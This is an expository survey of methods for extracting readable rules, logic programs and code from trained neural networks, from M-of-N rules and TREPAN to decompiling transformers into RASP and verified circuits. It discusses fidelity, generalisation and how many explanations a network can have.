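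Whether ordinary trained networks have structure that would help in this way is an empirical question. Adolfi and colleagues accept that they might, but think the evidence so far suggests they don't, because current methods for finding circuits perform unevenly. Their view seems reasonable for large networks, although a method can perform badly for reasons other than the hardness of the problem.

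An explanation that a computer can find quickly may still be hard for a person to understand. Barceló and colleagues say that their measure is only a formal stand-in for interpretability. If the car used a single perceptron on raw pixels, a computer could find the smallest sufficient reason for a stop almost at once, but that reason might be a list of several thousand pixel values.

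## Extracting rules from a trained network

An exact rewriting of a network as a tree is usually too large to read, so researchers who want rules mostly use an approximation. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) distinguishes the two main kinds of method by the information they use. *Decompositional* methods derive rules from the network's parameters, one unit or layer at a time. *Pedagogical* methods use only the network's behaviour. They run the network on many inputs, record the outputs and fit a readable model to them. *Eclectic* methods combine the two approaches.

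An engineer who reads a rule off a network's weights can know what a unit does with untested inputs. Extracting rules only by running the network doesn't provide this knowledge, but the same method works on any model, whatever its size or architecture.

### Reading a rule off one unit

For example, a threshold unit might have four yes-or-no inputs, A, B, C and D, with weights 6.1, 5.9, 6.0 and 0.2, and switch on when the weighted sum is above 11. A single one of A, B and C is not enough, even with D, because the largest such sum is 6.1 + 0.2 = 6.3. Any two of them are enough, even without D, because the smallest such sum is 5.9 + 6.0 = 11.9. The unit is therefore on exactly when at least two of A, B and C are true. This rule matches the unit's output on all 16 possible inputs, so it is both sound and complete.

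Rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions" are known as M-of-N rules. They include "and" (all N of N) and "or" (1 of N). Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, turned this kind of reasoning into a six-step method:

1. Group the incoming weights of each unit by size. Here 6.1, 5.9 and 6.0 form one group and 0.2 forms another.
2. Replace each weight with its group's average, which gives 6.0 and 0.2.
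3. Drop the groups that cannot affect the result. The first group can contribute 0, 6, 12 or 18, and adding 0.2 never takes the total past 11, so D goes.
4. Retrain the thresholds while holding the weights fixed, because the first three steps may have changed when units switch on.
5. Write each unit as a rule with weights. If the threshold stays at 11, the rule is "on if 6.0 × (number of A, B, C that are true) is above 11".
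6. Remove the numbers where possible. Since 11 divided by 6.0 is about 1.8, the rule becomes "at least 2 of A, B, C".

Earlier methods searched for every subset of inputs that was enough to switch a unit on. For a unit that needs at least two of the inputs A, B and C, they would return the three rules "A and B", "A and C" and "B and C". That is still readable, but "at least 5 of 10" becomes 252 rules, and the search grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

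In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, a shorter paper on the same method, Towell and Shavlik illustrate step 3 with a unit that has three weights of about 6.1, four of about 1.1 and a threshold of 10.9. One large weight and all four small ones add up to 10.5, which is below the threshold, so the small ones can be dropped. With a fifth small weight, the sum would be 11.6, and dropping the group would change the unit's behaviour. Where this exact check does not remove a group, the method also drops any group that makes no difference on the training examples. This second check relies on the network's behaviour, which is probably why some later writers call the method eclectic.

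Towell and Shavlik tested their method on DNA sequences. One task was to recognise promoters, the places where a cell starts reading a gene. They began with rules from the biological literature, which classified about half of the examples correctly. A program called KBANN translated these rules into the initial weights of a network, and training then adjusted the weights. The rules they extracted from the trained network classified new sequences at least as well as the network did, although the difference was no longer statistically significant once they had improved the network's training.

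The extracted rules were more complicated than "at least 2 of A, B, C". One adds 3.8 for each match in one group of DNA positions and 3.0 for each match in another, subtracts points for matches in three others, and requires a total above 10. Towell and Shavlik admit that the rules are "somewhat murky", but the rules replaced a network with about 3,000 connections.

### Units that are partly on

The reduction to "at least two of A, B and C" depends on every input being 0 or 1. If A, B and C are hidden units with a smooth activation function, they can also take values in between. Suppose A and B are both 0.91 and C is 0. Rounding gives two units on, so the rule predicts that the next unit will switch on, but the weighted sum is 10.92, which is below the threshold. Whether the unit switches on now depends on D, the input that the method discarded. If D is 1, the sum rises to 11.12 and the unit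 switches on. The opposite error can also occur. If A is 1 and B and C are both 0.45, only A counts as on, so the rule predicts that the unit will stay off, but the sum is about 11.5 and it switches on.

Towell and Shavlik made this less likely by using a steeper activation function when they retrained the thresholds, which pushes units towards 0 or 1, as their method assumes. They also assumed that training had not changed what each unit stood for, so the names from the original biological rules still applied. Both assumptions held fairly well in networks that started out as rules, but Towell and Shavlik say that networks with random starting weights violate them.

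ReLU units are a bigger problem because their activation has no upper limit. If A is a ReLU unit with an activation of 2, it contributes 12.2, which is enough to switch on the next unit by itself. No single meaning of "A is on" then makes the M-of-N rule true. Rules for these networks have to specify activation levels, such as "A is above 1.8", and someone has to find the levels that matter.

### TREPAN: growing a tree from the network's answers

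A pedagogical method extracts rules without interpreting the network's hidden units. The best-known early example is TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1996. It builds a decision tree that imitates a network. Its main advantage over ordinary tree learning is that it can get as many labelled examples as it needs, because the network can label any input.

1. TREPAN runs the network on the training inputs and uses the network's outputs as labels, in place of the original ones.
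2. It starts with a tree that has a single leaf and then repeatedly chooses a leaf to split. For each leaf, it multiplies the share of inputs that reach the leaf by the share of those on which tree and network disagree. A leaf that receives 60 per cent of inputs with 5 per cent disagreement scores 0.03. A leaf that receives only 10 per cent, but with 40 per cent disagreement, scores 0.04 and comes first.
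3. If too few training inputs reach the chosen leaf, TREPAN generates new ones that satisfy all the tests on the path to it, and runs the network on them. It draws the value of each feature from a model of how that feature is distributed in the training data.
4. It then looks for the test that best separates the network's answers at this leaf. The test can be an M-of-N condition, which the search builds up from the best single condition.
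5. Splitting stops where nearly all the sampled inputs at a leaf get the same answer from the network, or when the tree reaches a size limit.

Step 3 matters most near the bottom of the tree. An ordinary learner that starts with 1,000 examples may have only a dozen left there, and a test that fits a dozen examples often does so by chance. TREPAN can generate several hundred more.

### Layer by layer through a deep network

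In the 2010s, researchers extended decompositional extraction to networks with several hidden layers. DeepRED (2016) starts at the output and fits a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the activations in the last hidden layer. This gives rules such as "if unit 1 is above 0.5 and unit 2 is below 0.3, stop". DeepRED then fits another tree to predict each of these conditions from the layer before, and repeats this step back to the inputs.

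Combining the rules for individual units takes the most computation. If there are ten ways for unit 1 to be above 0.5 and ten ways for unit 2 to be below 0.3, there are 100 ways to satisfy both conditions. A rule with four such conditions gives 10,000 combinations, and the number can multiply again at the next layer. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) presents ECLAIRE, a method that avoids this growth. It treats the whole condition "unit 1 is above 0.5 and unit 2 is below 0.3" as a single true-or-false label for each training input, and learns rules that predict the label directly from the raw inputs. It then pools the rules from different hidden layers and classifies by majority vote. This makes the running time polynomial instead of exponential.

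The ECLAIRE paper compares its method with a simple pedagogical baseline, which labels the training inputs with the network's outputs and fits rules to the labelled inputs without generating new ones.

| Task | ECLAIRE: fidelity | ECLAIRE: rules | Black-box baseline: fidelity | Black-box baseline: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Exactly one" of two inputs, with eight irrelevant inputs | 91.4% | 87 | 53.0% | 1 |
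| Breast cancer subtype from gene activity | 94.7% | 48 | 93.0% | 22 |
| Particle detection (MAGIC) | 87.4% | 396 | 85.4% | 58 |
| Particle detection (MiniBooNE) | 94.6% | 1,485 | 94.1% | 151 |
| Recognising 26 letters | 55.7% | 1,219 | 60.3% | 468 |

The first task is a strong case for looking inside the network. Testing a single input gives no information about the "exactly one" condition, so the baseline found no useful split and always gave the same answer. The network's hidden units had already combined the two inputs, much as the two units for the fault lamp do, and ECLAIRE could use those combinations. Its rules were right on 91.8 per cent of inputs, compared with 96.6 per cent for the network. DeepRED came close in fidelity, at 88.1 per cent, but needed an average of about 9,150 rules.

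The other rows are less favourable. On the cancer and particle tasks, access to the hidden layers raised fidelity by at most two percentage points and produced between two and ten times as many rules. Both methods did badly on the letters, where ECLAIRE's rules were right 55.7 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the network. The baseline was also fairly weak. A method that queries the network, as TREPAN does, might have done better on "exactly one", since Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues note that trees can learn this kind of task from enough data.

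Later fidelity figures are higher. *Bern2Edge* (2026) reports 91.8 per cent on the MAGIC data. Its rules come from a different kind of network, built on Bernstein polynomials, so part of the improvement may come from the network being easier to describe.

DeepRED and ECLAIRE count as decompositional, but they fit trees to activations recorded on a sample of inputs, whereas Towell and Shavlik extracted rules directly from the weights. Their rules for a hidden layer therefore depend on the sample as much as a pedagogical method's rules for the output do.

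### A logic program that keeps the hidden layers

Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, also fit trees to activations, but they keep the hidden units in the result. Their system produces a program for an answer set solver, a tool that works out what follows from a set of logical rules. They aim for the program to represent the trained network, with one solution for each input–output pair, though they say this holds only "in the ideal case".

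Their smallest example is a network with two yes-or-no inputs and hidden layers of four and two units, trained to compute "exactly one". The program comes to six rules, which amount to this:

- The answer is 0 if the first unit of the second hidden layer is at or below −0.372, and 1 otherwise.
- That unit is at or below −0.372 if the second unit of the first hidden layer is at or below 0.223, or above 0.746.
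- The second unit is at or below 0.223 if both inputs are at or below 0, and above 0.746 if both inputs are above 0.

Chained together, these rules give 0 when the inputs are equal and 1 when they differ, which is correct for all four input combinations. They also show which hidden units perform the computation, which ECLAIRE's rules do not.

The cut-off at 0 comes from the data, where each input was either 0 or 1, so any boundary between them would have fitted equally well. Suppose the first input is 0.001 and the second is 0. The program treats the first as "above 0" and answers 1. The network's activation functions are smooth, so a tiny change in an input changes its output only slightly. For a small enough value, the network must still answer 0, as it does for two zeros, unless its output for two zeros lies exactly on the boundary between the classes. The program therefore disagrees with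 the network on some inputs very close to two zeros, even though it matches the network on every input it was built from.

On the ten-input version of "exactly one", the best program was right on 94 per cent of test inputs and its network on 96.3 per cent. On a harder task, in which the answer depends on three inputs, the program scored 83.4 per cent and the network 91.9 per cent. The program's size grows in proportion to the network's, which is much better than DeepRED's exponential growth, but Trieu and Son accept that a person might struggle to read it and suggest using it for analysis instead. When they counted how often each hidden unit appeared in the rules, a few appeared far more often than the rest, so they trained a network with 10 hidden units in place of 128. Its accuracy was 92.1 per cent, no worse than the larger network's.

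Trieu and Son use "fidelity" for a comparison of the program's accuracy with the network's. This is a weaker measure than how often the two give the same output for the same input. Two models that are each right on 90 of 100 inputs have the same accuracy, but they disagree on 20 inputs if their mistakes fall on different ones. On the three-input task, where the accuracies are 83.4 and 91.9 per cent, the program and the network could agree on anywhere from about 75 to 91 per cent of inputs.

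### Full agreement on test data, different behaviour elsewhere

A wrong rule can have perfect fidelity, even true fidelity counted input by input, as the stopping rule with the cyclist showed. For example, the unit for "at least two of A, B and C" could control a car's brakes, where A means that the radar detects an obstacle, B that the camera detects one, and C that the map shows a crossing. The car would brake if both sensors detect an obstacle, or if one does and the map shows a crossing.

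Engineers collect data from test drives in clear weather, when radar and camera always agree. If both detect an obstacle, the car brakes whatever the map shows. It drives on if neither does, because a crossing on the map is not enough to make it brake. On these data the rule "brake if the radar detects an obstacle" has a fidelity of 100 per cent, and more test drives in clear weather would not change that.

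In fog, the camera and the radar can disagree:

| Radar | Camera | Crossing | Network | Extracted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Drive on | Brake |
| Yes | No | Yes | Brake | Brake |
| No | Yes | No | Drive on | Drive on |
| No | Yes | Yes | Brake | Drive on |

The rule now mispredicts the network's output in half of the cases. In the last row, it predicts that the car will drive on, but the car brakes. Anyone who reads the weights can immediately rule out "radar only". TREPAN can also rule it out if it draws the three values separately, because its artificial inputs will include cases in which the sensors disagree.

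*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026), which shares its name with a 1990s method, reports results for inputs outside the usual range. The program starts with 100 rule sets and gives each two scores, one for the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the network and one that rewards having fewer conditions. It then recombines and mutates the better rule sets for 200 generations. Kodavanti and colleagues trained the networks, which were small classifiers for three medical datasets, only on patients whose measurements were near the middle of the range, and kept patients with extreme values for a separate test.

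On the middle 80 per cent of the breast cancer data, the network classified every held-out patient correctly. The evolved rules were right 94.7 per cent of the time, so their fidelity was also 94.7 per cent. They averaged only 1.5 conditions in total. The rules for heart disease had seven conditions and were about as accurate as the network (89.3 against 88.8 per cent), while those for diabetes had about six and were 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the network.

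On breast cancer patients with extreme values, the network's accuracy fell to 75.9 per cent, while the rules were still right for 92.5 per cent. Kodavanti and colleagues treat this as a success, and it is one for a hospital that wants to replace the network with the rules. But the rules are a poor guide to how the network behaves, because they can only be more accurate than the network by disagreeing with it. The two accuracies imply that rules and network agreed on at most 83 per cent of these patients, and possibly on as few as 68 per cent. An inspector who judged the network by these rules would conclude that it handles extreme cases well, and so miss a serious fault.

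Artificial inputs are the obvious remedy, but Kodavanti and colleagues tried them to see whether they could extract rules without the original training data. They generated random values within the range of each measurement, recorded the network's answers and evolved rules to match. In general the rules became less accurate on real patients. In one breast cancer setting, accuracy fell from 89.9 to 82.4 per cent. They suggest that the network behaves poorly where it had little training data, and that the rules used part of their limited capacity to imitate it there. A short rule set can't match a complicated network everywhere, so the choice of inputs determines where the two will differ.

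### Images and language-model judges

None of these methods works well on raw images, where a condition on a single pixel means almost nothing. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2023) replaces only the layers after an image network's last convolutional layer. That layer contains *kernels*, small filters that respond to particular visual patterns anywhere in the image. For each image, the system reduces every kernel's response to 1 or 0. A rule learner then finds rules that predict the class from these values. Another algorithm names each kernel after what it responds to, so the condition "kernel 52 is on" might become "bathtub".

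The rules then run as part of the classifier, which makes them fully explicit logic. But whatever makes kernel 52 respond stays in the weights, and reducing its response to 1 or 0 brings back the problem of units that are partly on. In the 2024 version, Padalkar, Wang and Gupta combined the method with training that makes each class depend on few kernels. This made the rule sets much smaller without reducing accuracy or fidelity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review by Sawant and Krejčí (2026), reports a reduction of more than 60 per cent in many cases.

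*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) presents GloVE, a method for extracting rules from language models that judge whether a prompt is harmful. One judge wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish before cooking them. To explain such a decision, a second language model proposes reasons for and against it. LIME then hides words in the prompt to find which ones affected the judge's answer, and a language model discards any reason that these words do not support. The result is a statement such as "harmful because of cutting off heads, despite the culinary context". GloVE collects these statements from a whole dataset, groups similar reasons under a common label and checks that each label covers its group, producing a list of general rules.

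Gajcin and colleagues tested GloVE with two judges, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard, on seven datasets. Fidelity ranged from 57 to 98 per cent, and the rules were at most 10 percentage points less accurate than the judge. The highest figures are the least informative. SimpleSafetyTests, where fidelity was 95 and 97 per cent, consists entirely of harmful prompts, so a rule that labels everything harmful would closely match any judge that flags nearly all of them. On the four datasets that mix harmful and harmless text, fidelity was between 57 and 84 per cent.

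The rules also did little to help people predict a judge's decisions. In a small study with 18 participants, those who had seen GloVE's rules predicted 60 per cent of the decisions correctly, compared with 58 per cent for those who had seen rules from an older method. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. Fidelity measures how well rules match a model when they are applied correctly, but a condition like "weapon-making request" leaves a good deal to the reader's judgement.

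### Sparse interactions: one logical model per input

In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) make the much broader claim that inference in many kinds of network, including language models, can be restated as a small number of symbolic "interactions".

The method starts with one input and divides it into about ten variables, such as ten words of a prompt or ten patches of an image. With ten variables, hiding every combination gives 1,024 versions of the input. The method runs the network on each version and records one number, such as how strongly the network favours the correct class. It then fits a formula to these numbers that adds up two kinds of contributions. An AND interaction contributes its amount if all the variables in a group are visible, and an OR interaction does so if at least one is.

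Suppose an image contains a red light and a pedestrian, and the score for "stop" is 0 when both are hidden and 1 when either or both are visible. One OR interaction of size 1 reproduces all four scores. Three AND interactions also reproduce them, with values of 1 for the red light, 1 for the pedestrian and −1 for the two together. The fitting procedure minimizes the sum of the interactions' absolute values, which is 1 for the single OR and 3 for the ANDs, so it selects the OR.

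A formula of this kind can always match the scores, because ten variables have 1,024 subsets, and one adjustable AND term for each subset is enough to reproduce any 1,024 numbers, even random ones. The interesting result is that the networks needed so few terms. On average, between about 10 and 79 of the 2,048 possible interactions had a noticeable effect, depending on the model. With only the 100 largest, the formula accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation in the networks' scores.

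Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. If a network's average score rises steadily and without sudden jumps as more of the input becomes visible, the number of noticeable interactions has an upper limit. The limit depends on how far positive and negative interactions cancel out. They measured this cancellation in real networks but did not derive it.

The formula for one image describes only what the network would do if parts of that image were hidden, so it does not provide a procedure that covers all inputs. An image without a pedestrian has no pedestrian to hide, so its formula cannot contain the other half of the stopping rule. The image experiments also used only the ten most active of 25 blocks as variables and left the rest of the image visible.

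Some interactions recur from one input to another. For a network that detects glasses in photographs of faces, a list of the 100 most common interactions included 83 per cent of those that mattered in an average photograph. For a network that classifies three-dimensional shapes, the figure was 69 per cent for motorbikes. But the list records only which parts of a face or motorbike act together, not how much each interaction contributes, so nobody can calculate the network's answer from it. Zhang and colleagues say that the explanation is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes. A researcher has to run the network on a new photograph to find out its answer, and run it again on hundreds of partly hidden copies to explain that answer in terms of interactions.

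## Recovering programs from trained transformers

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and predicts the next one. At each position it keeps a list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which at first encodes only the token and its position. Every layer adds to this list in two steps. First, several *attention heads* compare the position with itself and all earlier ones to set a weight for each, then add a weighted average of the information found there. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately and adds its result. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

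Attention works on sequences of any length up to a maximum, so an explanation of a transformer should cover different lengths. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, point out that circuits usually depend on an input template and length, whereas a program treats tokens and positions as variables. For example, researchers studying how a model continues "Anna and Ben went out. Ben gave the keys to" with "Anna" may find a circuit that picks out the name mentioned only once, but its connections run between particular positions in this kind of sentence. To copy a list, a program needs only the instruction to find the current item in the original list and take the one after it, while a circuit needs connections to every position because the next item could be anywhere in the list.

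These programs are written in a version of RASP, a language that other researchers designed in 2021 around the operations a transformer can perform. A compiler called Tracr can turn a RASP program into transformer weights. Theorists had also conjectured that if a task has a short RASP program, a transformer trained on short inputs will handle longer ones. That would make sense if training produces such programs inside the network, but the theory shows only that transformers could contain them. Huang and colleagues tried to extract such programs from models trained in the ordinary way.

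### From 16 million lines to three

Their method starts with an exact translation. Each part of the transformer becomes one or more lines of code, using four main instructions:

| Instruction | Effect | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `select` | Scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one | Comparison in an attention head |
| `aggregate` | Averages a variable over positions, weighted by those scores | Averaging in an attention head |
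| `element_wise_op` | Transforms variables at each position separately | MLP |
| `project` | Turns a variable into scores for the next token | Output step |

A program begins with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. Most later variables are averages of these two, so their entries still stand for particular tokens or positions, unlike single numbers in the residual stream, which usually have no meaning on their own.

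The main obstacle is *layer normalisation*, a step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its spread. The divisor changes with the input, so the effect of each contribution depends on the others. The translation works if a fixed number can replace the divisor without changing what the model does. The stream is then a sum, so calculations on it split into separate terms. In the first layer, for example, the stream is a token part plus a position part. An attention head compares two positions by multiplying their streams, which gives four products: token with token, token with position, position with token and position with position. Each product becomes a `select` line.

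With four heads per layer, the full translation of a one-layer model has 56 lines and that of a four-layer model has 16,201,616. Each layer turns one variable into ten, because the variable can skip the heads or pass through any one of them, and each of those five versions can then skip the MLP or pass through it. The two starting variables become 20 after one layer, 200 after two, 2,000 after three and 20,000 after four. Each head also has a `select` line for every pair of variables available to it, which comes to 4 × 2,000 × 2,000, or 16 million lines, in the fourth layer.

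To make the program readable, Huang and colleagues remove every part that has little effect on the output. They attach an adjustable gate to each connection, which either keeps the connection or replaces what it carries with a constant. Training then adjusts the gates and constants to keep the outputs close to the original model's while using as few connections as possible. Because 16 million lines are too many to handle at once, the method first prunes whole connections between heads and MLPs, then the separate paths through the remaining connections, and finally single `select` lines.

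The surviving lines still contain matrices and small networks taken from the model. The method tries to replace them with *primitives*, simple operations from a prepared library, such as "the tokens are equal", "one position earlier" or "keep only the largest value". It accepts a replacement only if the program still behaves like the model. If no primitive fits, a person has to work out from examples what the operation does.

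For a model trained to find the most frequent character in a string, the result is three lines, shown here in slightly simplified notation:

```
a1 = aggregate(token)
logits1 = project(a1)
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The first line has no `select`, so all positions have equal weight, and `a1` holds each character's share of the string. For "abbcb", ignoring the start and end markers, the shares are 0.2 for a, 0.6 for b and 0.2 for c. The second line uses each share as the score of the same character. The third turns the scores into probabilities, which keeps their order, so the answer is b. The program does not depend on the length of the string. The one-layer and four-layer models both reduce to these three lines, although one translation was almost 300,000 times longer than the other.

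Other programs are less obvious. To copy a list without repeated items, such as 14, 23, 6, 9, the program first records at each position which item came just before. After writing 23, it looks for the position whose recorded item is 23 and finds 6. For brackets nested up to four deep, the program must determine when another opening bracket is allowed. Averaging gives each symbol's share of the sequence rather than its count, but the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share represents a count of one. After six opening and three closing brackets, the shares are 0.6 for opening brackets, 0.3 for closing brackets and 0.1 for the marker. The difference between the bracket shares is 0.3, which is below the limit of four times 0.1, so the program allows another opening bracket.

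### Which models had a short program

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers with one to four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The tasks included sorting, counting and copying, along with 17 *formal languages*, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as correctly nested brackets. For a formal language, the model had to list every symbol that could come next. The researchers counted a decompilation as successful if the program matched the model on at least 90 per cent of random inputs.

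| | Models that handled longer inputs | Decompiled | Models that did not | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

These figures cover the best model for each task. When Huang and colleagues trained ten models per task from different random starting weights, the models that generalised were not always the ones that could be decompiled. On a task that interleaves three strings of bits and asks for the majority bit in each, no model generalised well, yet two could be decompiled. All ten models trained to copy strings with unique pairs of neighbouring tokens generalised, but the method failed on three.

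When the method fails on a model that does not generalise, the researchers regard the failure as a finding about transformers, since such models probably rely on heuristics that can't be written as a short program. Some of their evidence supports this. Six models were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but poor on the longest inputs. When the program had to match only the short inputs, the method decompiled three of the six but still failed on the other three. A model can evidently be accurate on familiar inputs without using a procedure that this method can make readable.

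The five failures on languages where the model did generalise are harder to interpret. For one of them, theory suggests that no program exists in a closely related version of RASP. But the method also failed on brackets nested up to three deep, although it succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve. A short program for depth three must exist, because changing the limit in the depth-four program would produce one. The model may compute the answer differently, or it may use a similar program that the method missed because the model's layer normalisation could not be made linear.

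### What a 90 per cent match leaves unexplained

The threshold is stricter for tasks that output a sequence, because a single wrong token makes the whole input count as a mismatch. If errors on 100 output tokens were independent, a 90 per cent match would require about 99.9 per cent agreement per token. The task of finding the most frequent character has only one answer per string, so a successful program may disagree with the model on one string in ten.

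Those strings need not be a random tenth. They could all be near ties, where the model might use some additional mechanism. The rule "stop if there is a red light", which ignores pedestrians, would have passed this threshold on the first set of road images. The average match after all the steps was 95 per cent, so many programs did better than the minimum, but the average doesn't show which inputs remain unexplained.

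People also still have to do much of the interpretation. Primitives replaced only 34 per cent of the `select` operations, 30 per cent of the `project` operations and 19 per cent of the MLP operations in the published programs. One line of the sorting program still contains a learned function. Huang and colleagues tried it on 12 sample inputs and concluded that it picks out the largest entry, or ends the output if no entry stands out. That seems sensible, but it brings back the older problem of describing a network from a sample of its behaviour.

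Programs recovered from a trained transformer are better evidence about its internals than rules fitted only to its outputs. They are made of parts of the model that reproduce most of its behaviour when the other parts are replaced with constants. But those constants were trained to preserve the model's outputs, so this doesn't show that the removed parts never matter.

### Transformers designed for extraction

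*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these difficulties by changing the network before training. Its Discrete Transformer keeps intermediate results as separate numbers, and each component appends a new number instead of adding to a shared stream. An attention head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP usually takes just two numbers as input. Training begins with soft mixtures of all the available choices and gradually hardens them until each component uses only particular inputs.

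The extraction method then checks whether each attention head either goes back a fixed number of positions or takes the largest or smallest value in a recent window. For each MLP, a program called PySR searches for a short formula that fits the recorded inputs and outputs. The method assembles the pieces into Python code, working backwards from the output.

One task applied the fault lamp's rule, "exactly one", to the current and previous bits. If the bits are a and b, the extracted code simplifies to a + b − 2ab, which is correct in all four cases. For inputs of 0.7 and 0.2, the formula gives 0.62, the correct probability for independent events. The network need not output 0.62 there, because PySR was fitted to the MLP's behaviour only on bits of 0 and 1. An MLP made of ReLU units is also piecewise linear, so it cannot multiply fractions exactly across a range of inputs. The formula describes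 the network on the inputs it was trained for, but may be more accurate than the network between them.

The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for an earlier method, MIPS. MIPS works on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state from each step to the next. It uses an additional network to convert the hidden states to integers, then searches for formulas that fit them. Because it relies on integers, MIPS is unsuitable for tasks with continuous values, such as the height of a falling object. The Discrete Transformer produced programs with small errors on all five such tasks. Zhang, Bi and colleagues left out tasks whose rules PySR's standard operators cannot express, such as recognising palindromes, so the high success rate applies to problems that suit the method.

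Making the network readable in this way also makes it less capable. The three-line program that finds the most frequent character averages over the whole string in one step. A head that copies a single value can't do that, and Zhang, Bi and colleagues acknowledge that tasks which combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer. Their method also can't explain a transformer that someone else has already trained.

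A milder restriction is to keep the usual architecture but force most of the weights to be zero. Researchers at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). When they compared sparse and dense models that predicted text about equally well, the sparse models' circuits for a set of simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller. These circuits were both sufficient and necessary for the tasks, since disabling their few units while leaving the rest of the network intact severely impaired performance.

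In a dense model, a single weight can contribute to many circuits and do something different in each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also says that sparse models keep "some" of their ability to model language, which suggests that sparsity reduces that ability. To recover a program from a small circuit, a person still has to work out what the circuit computes.

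An explanation of a sparse model does not automatically apply to the dense model that people use. The OpenAI researchers address this with *bridges*, linear maps that convert activations in an existing dense model into those of a sparse one and back. They train the sparse model and the bridges together so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers still predicts text well. If this works reliably, engineers could study a mechanism in the sparse model and test it in the dense one.

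### Circuits with provable guarantees

For small image classifiers, the verifier that Hadad and colleagues use can give stronger evidence than random tests that a circuit matches the full network. The user chooses a set of images, a maximum change to each image and a tolerance. The verifier can then prove that the circuit's output scores stay within the tolerance of the full network's for every image within the permitted change of a chosen one. To do this, the method joins the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and the verifier bounds the difference between their outputs.

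A circuit whose scores stay within a set tolerance of the network's can still reach a different decision if the network's top two scores are close. Suppose the tolerance is 0.2 and the network gives "stop sign" a score of 3.0. If the runner-up has 2.5, the circuit must give "stop sign" at least 2.8 and the runner-up at most 2.7, so the decision is the same. If the runner-up has 2.9, the circuit might score it above "stop sign".

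The guarantee described so far assumes that the components outside the circuit stay at fixed values, such as zero. Hadad and colleagues offer another, which requires the circuit's scores on the selected images to stay within the tolerance whenever those components take values they could have for inputs in a chosen region. Circuits found in the usual way, with the outside components set to zero or to their average, met this standard in 33 to 63 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset and the method. Circuits found with the verifier always met it, but for traffic signs the search took about 48 minutes per circuit.

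The experiments did not include transformers, and neither guarantee establishes what a circuit represents. For example, a verifier can prove that 30 components reproduce a network's scores without showing whether they detect pedestrians or red lights.

### Many explanations of one network

The toy network with six components had more than one correct explanation, and a trained network can have thousands. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exactly one". They searched it exhaustively and found 85 circuits that computed the rule perfectly without the rest of the network. For each circuit, they listed the ways to read its units as logic gates consistent with the activations. Each circuit had about 536 such readings on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

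They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for the same rule and looking for places in the network that could implement them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number, at least up to four rules, perhaps because less of the network was left unused.

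These totals count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, a distinction that may not matter to someone who only wants to know the procedure. Programs remove some of this ambiguity. Huang and colleagues decompiled ten models trained on the task of finding the most frequent character. Pruning left seven different arrangements of components, but all ten models gave the same program.

Programs that make the same predictions can still use different algorithms. On one task, predicting the motion of a spring, the Discrete Transformer usually learned the rule yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ, where x is the input and y the position. When Zhang, Bi and colleagues hid the two most recent positions, the network instead learned yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁. Substituting the first formula for yₜ₋₁ into itself produces the second, so both predict the same motion. But they use different past values, so corrupting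 yₜ₋₃ would directly disturb only the second.

Such disagreements have also arisen in published research. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites a case in which two research groups explained how the same model solved an algorithmic task. Both explanations appeared valid, but they described inconsistent mechanisms.

One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues accept that people who want to predict or control a model may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know when the car will stop, but less satisfactory for an engineer who plans to change one part of the network, because rival explanations may imply changing different parts.

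Researchers can also require more of an explanation than that it match the model. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a quite different account. They suggest also requiring a causal justification for everything the explanation leaves out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would judge an explanation partly by its success on new data and by whether it is "hard to vary", meaning that no small change would improve its balance of accuracy and complexity. They also value simplicity, though they note that different measures of it can rank the same explanations differently.

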